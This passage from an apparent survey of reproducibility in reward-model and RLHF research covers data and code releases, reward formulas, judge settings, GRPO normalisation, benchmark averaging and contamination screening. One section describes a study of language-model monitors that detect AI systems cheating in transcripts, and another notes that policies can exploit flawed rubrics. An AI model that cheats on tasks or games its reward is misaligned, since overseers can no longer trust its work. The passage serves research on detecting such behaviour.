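| *RewardBench 2* | June 2025 | New benchmark | Test cases | At most 11 months |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | July 2025 | Links to weights and a GitHub page | Weights of the reward models | None apparent for the weights |
| Weng and colleagues | May 2026 | Data first, full code later | Prompt templates and settings in the paper | No date given |
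| Quan and colleagues | October 2026 | Data and code on publication | Detector prompt and settings in the paper | No date given |

The table covers a selection of papers and leaves out those with unclear release records, which probably makes reward-model research look more open than it is. It therefore can't be used to estimate a release rate for the field.

Even a dated model page doesn't establish how long the lag was. The hosting company Featherless has a page for another reward model, *RM R1 DeepSeek Distilled Qwen 32B* (2025), that gives May 6, 2025 as the publication date. But the page, like a code repository, may have been private at first, so the date may be earlier than the public release.

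### Data first, code later

Weng and colleagues don't train a reward model. Instead, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, which is a weighted list of things a good answer should do. Another language model turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into small programs called checkers. During training, a third model compares each answer with the rubric and also rates its overall quality. If a prompt has at least one checker, the reward is

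R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

where s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the share of checkers that the answer passes, and s_g is the overall rating. All three lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 on the rubric, passes half of its checkers and gets an overall rating of 0.7. With α = 1, its reward is 0.67. Weng and colleagues lower α to zero over 800 training steps, and by then the same answer earns 0.65.

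The first package is meant to contain the training prompts, plus the rubrics and checkers for two reward-model benchmarks. The paper gives the judge's prompts, and the judge is an open-weight model, so a reader could recompute the benchmark scores without GPT-5 but would have to write some of the code.

Repeating the reinforcement learning would be much harder. The appendix doesn't list the rubrics for the 13,000 training prompts among the package's contents. A reader would have to regenerate them with GPT-5, which would probably write somewhat different ones each time because the original settings included random sampling. The limitations section mentions a broader release, also subject to approval, that includes "generated rubrics", parsing scripts and training configurations, so the missing rubrics may still be released.

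Releasing data first makes sense, since data is harder to replace than code. But outsiders can't see how far the internal approval has got, and Weng and colleagues give no deadline. Repeating the work would also take a lot of hardware. Each of the four main training runs took 672 to 1,728 GPU-hours, not counting the 16 processors that ran the judge.

"Upon publication" is a clearer condition, but it still sets no date. Quan and colleagues have already posted their preprint, so they must mean a later event, such as acceptance or publication in the proceedings. If a conference rejects the paper, the release could slip by months.

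The promised package covers the reported experiments but includes only 70,911 of the benchmark's 92,761 rows. The code is supposed to rebuild the rest from the original sources. This follows the sources' distribution rules, but if a source disappears, nobody will be able to rebuild its part of the benchmark.

### What breaks when one artifact is missing

Bradley–Terry reward models learn from choices between two answers, while regression models learn to predict ratings of single answers. Before *HelpSteer2-Preference*, no public dataset allowed a properly matched comparison of the two, so if one type did better, its training data might have been the reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* added preference labels to answers that already had ratings, so both types could learn from the same answers.

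Missing data also limits what readers can learn from a strong result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average, and based on ablations, it attributes the success to careful curation as well as the amount of data. Readers can use the weights to check the benchmark scores, but without the preference pairs they can't repeat the curation experiments or search the training data for benchmark questions.

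When a reward model's weights are public, other researchers can train against exactly the same reward. Weng and colleagues compared their own reward with a Skywork model's, using the same training prompts and settings for both. The policy's average score on three benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 44.2 with the Skywork reward and to 49.9 with their own. Without the public weights, they would have had to train a substitute for the Skywork model, and a poor result could have been due to flaws in the substitute.

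**Judge prompts.** Reproducing the scores of a language-model judge requires more than the model's name. Quan and colleagues gave language models transcripts of an AI system's work and asked how likely it was that the system had cheated. They measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen cheating example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one.

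Removing the AI system's written reasoning from the transcripts raised a small Qwen judge's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger Qwen judge's from 0.977 to 0.950. A paper that doesn't describe how the transcripts were prepared therefore omits a step that can help one judge and hurt another. Quan and colleagues print the full detector prompt and describe the preparation in detail.

When a study uses a commercial model as a judge, the company can withdraw the model before the study ends. Quan and colleagues lost access to Grok 4.1 Fast after it had scored 4,602 of the 5,021 examples. They couldn't test it on the last of six data sources, so they had to leave it out of several comparisons. Unless another provider still offers the model, nobody can complete the test or repeat the finished part.

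The promised package excludes raw API responses. Adding them would be easy and would at least let readers recompute the published Grok scores. Three of the other judges are also commercial models, and only one of those has a date in its listed name. The two Llama models are safer choices for a long-lived benchmark because their weights are public.

Weng and colleagues took more precautions with GPT-5. They used a fixed version, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and plan to release the benchmark rubrics it wrote. OpenAI could retire that version, but the rubrics would still be usable.

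Weng and colleagues also tested rubrics from an open-weight Qwen model as a replacement. With these, the full method's score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 85.1 to 84.5. When they used the rubric score alone, the average fell from 77.0 to 75.0, and the score on questions with several correct answers fell by 10.9 points. The result is encouraging for the full method, but they didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with the new rubrics. A small difference in benchmark scores could grow during training, when the policy has thousands of chances to exploit a badly written criterion.

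### How implementation details spread

Hugging Face's lists of PPO and RLHF details are the best-known examples of researchers documenting what papers omit. Its TL;DR project also released training code, which OpenAI's original release lacked. Newer papers increasingly include such details in the main text or an appendix, and other groups adopt them.

One example comes from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that many teams now use instead of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages the answer. The usual version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

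*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a September report from Amazon on training a 106-billion-parameter model, explains why this division can do harm. Suppose one of 16 answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Before the division, that answer's advantage is 0.94. If it earns only 0.1, its advantage is 0.094. After the division, the advantage is 3.75 in both cases, so a tiny difference that may just be noise in the judge's scores has as much influence as a real success.

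Chang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in this setting. The run without the division scored higher at every matched check on held-out questions, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7. With only one pair of runs, some of the gap may be chance, but the arithmetic is a good reason to expect a difference.

Quan and colleagues also dropped the division, as did Weng and colleagues, who then multiplied every advantage by six. Weng and colleagues report a KL coefficient of 0.001, as do Chang and colleagues for their search-agent training. All else being equal, multiplying the advantages by six makes the KL penalty one sixth as strong relative to the reward. Someone who dropped the division and copied the KL coefficient, but left out the multiplication, would get a different balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

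Libraries provide this kind of detail as working code. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl are popular libraries for training language models with reinforcement learning. Quan and colleagues used TRL. Weng and colleagues tried verl and another library, slime, and used slime for their main results unless they state otherwise.

A fix in a shared library can help everyone who uses it. For example, some large models send each token to only a few of their many internal "experts". The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can choose different experts for the same token, so they assign it different probabilities. The public version of the slime library can record the choices made during generation and reuse them in training. Chang and colleagues used this feature and list it among the things that made their training stable.

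A bug can spread in the same way. If two groups get the same result with the same faulty library, they haven't confirmed each other's work. Groups also modify the libraries they borrow. Chang and colleagues used an Amazon adaptation of slime, and Raoof and colleagues extended copies of two other public frameworks for OpenThoughts-Agent. In such cases, a reader needs the changes as well as the name of the original library.

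Recording exact software versions is the easiest habit to copy. Quan and colleagues give the exact versions of four libraries, including release 1.7.0 of TRL, and promise a file that records them. Chang and colleagues used Harbor, a framework for evaluating agents, but say in their reference list that they did not record which release. It's good that they disclose this, but one command at the time of the experiment would have recorded the version.

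### Common benchmarks

Shared benchmarks let researchers compare reward models without training a policy on each one. RewardBench measures how often a model gives the better of two answers to the same prompt a higher score. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

Much of that drop may come from the format. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one good answer and three bad ones, and a model must score the good one above all three. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would get only 73% of these questions right (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because an unusually weak good answer may lose to all three. The format therefore probably lowers scores by less than 17 points, but still by a substantial amount.

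Even with the same benchmark, two papers may calculate different averages. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties part of RewardBench 2, which covers questions with several correct answers, because it doesn't fit the paper's test format. Weng and colleagues include it. This decision can change which method wins:

| Average on RewardBench 2 | With Ties | Without Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues' method | 85.1 | 82.7 |
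| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B Llama version | 84.1 | 84.7 |

Both calculations are reasonable, but a reader who sees only "average score on RewardBench 2" might compare numbers that measure different things. Papers can avoid this by reporting the score for each part separately, as Weng and colleagues do.

*Beyond Rubrics* also uses 100 questions from each of the five remaining parts to develop its method and tests it on the rest. This design is fair for one paper, but any later score for the method on the full benchmark would include the 500 questions used to develop it.

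A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to do worse in RLHF. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation between RewardBench 2 and later performance, which suggests the newer benchmark is more useful. Still, the Skywork model was only one point behind Weng and colleagues' method on RewardBench 2 but 5.7 points behind after policy training. The method's checkers probably explain part of the larger gap, because two of the three final tests measure how well models follow explicit instructions.

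Papers can also test the finished policy on the same benchmark but score it differently. Weng and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both report scores on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The first group used GPT-4.1 as the judge and the second used Claude Sonnet 4, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

### Open recipes and borrowed reward models

Chang and colleagues complain that most papers on this stage of training read like summaries of the finished system instead of instructions for building it. They name Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, as one of a few exceptions. Raoof and colleagues release the training sets, data pipeline, experimental data and models for OpenThoughts-Agent, a newer open recipe.

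Rufus-Air gives unusually detailed training instructions. Chang and colleagues start with a public base model and train it in eight stages, from supervised learning to RLHF. They take the supervised data from 17 public datasets. They also report what worked, what failed and which conclusions come from experience instead of controlled experiments.

The instructions would still be difficult to follow. The training stack includes Amazon's own agent environment, and the search stage used an internal search service. The supervised stage alone ran for about 13 days on 512 GPUs, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues consider the recipe affordable for teams outside the leading laboratories, but a typical university group could afford only some of the later stages.

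For the final stage, Chang and colleagues used a public Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of training their own. They didn't have to collect new labels, and readers can use the same reward. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the difficult Arena-Hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The model maker's own version still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%. Chang and colleagues haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

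The borrowed reward model also limited what Chang and colleagues could train on. They tested HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset with varied tasks, but found that the model couldn't score its prompts reliably. The reward increased slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The model also couldn't reliably score prompts with complex instructions or agent tasks. They finally chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dataset with much shorter answers.

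Replacing the reward model would take more than changing a file name, because it could change which answers the length penalty affects. Chang and colleagues reduce the score of an overly long answer only if its original score is positive. A Bradley–Terry model's zero point is arbitrary, so it can differ from one reward model to another. The Skywork model gave even the preferred answers in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23, so a typical answer from that dataset would not be penalized, however long it was. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but make most of them subject to the penalty.

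If many groups use the same family of reward models, their policies may also learn the same unwanted behaviors. A second reward model from another source would be a useful check. Another size of Skywork-Reward-V2 would help less, because all eight models come from the same data project and probably score many responses similarly.

### Test questions in shared training data

Public datasets can spread test questions to every group that uses them. Chang and colleagues searched their 9 million supervised examples for questions from the benchmarks they planned to report. For mathematics and science tests, they first looked for shared eight-word phrases and found 26 contaminated pairs, each a training example and a test question. Of these, 25 involved AIME 24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition.

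They then used a language model to find training examples with a similar meaning and checked the closest matches by hand. This found another 42 pairs, so a search for shared phrases alone would have missed 62% of the 68 confirmed cases. Most were copies of AIME 24 problems, some with small changes in format.

The 68 pairs involved only 58 of the 9 million training examples. But an AIME edition has only 30 problems, so each correct answer is worth more than three percentage points. The model also went through the training data three times. If it had memorized the answers, even a few leaked problems could noticeably raise its score.

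Chang and colleagues removed all 658 confirmed and borderline examples, along with another 3,529 that overlapped with other benchmarks. Nearly all of the latter came from one synthetic collection of terminal tasks. Their main results use the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, which had far fewer matches. They acknowledge that some leaks may remain, but a team that trained on the same public data without screening it would have many more.

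Automatic filters need human judgment too. The phrase search also flagged 11,874 examples as possible copies of SWE-bench, a software-engineering test. Chang and colleagues traced these to standard testing code from a single task and kept them. Deleting every match would have removed a lot of harmless training data.

Overlap can also affect the choice of reward model. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, explains that RewardBench takes many of its examples from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Researchers also use those tests to evaluate finished policies. If a team picks the reward model with the best RewardBench score and then tests its policy on AlpacaEval, the test prompts may already have influenced that choice. Malik and colleagues avoided most of this problem in RewardBench 2 by collecting new prompts from people. The new prompts are public too, so future training sets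 will need screening for them.
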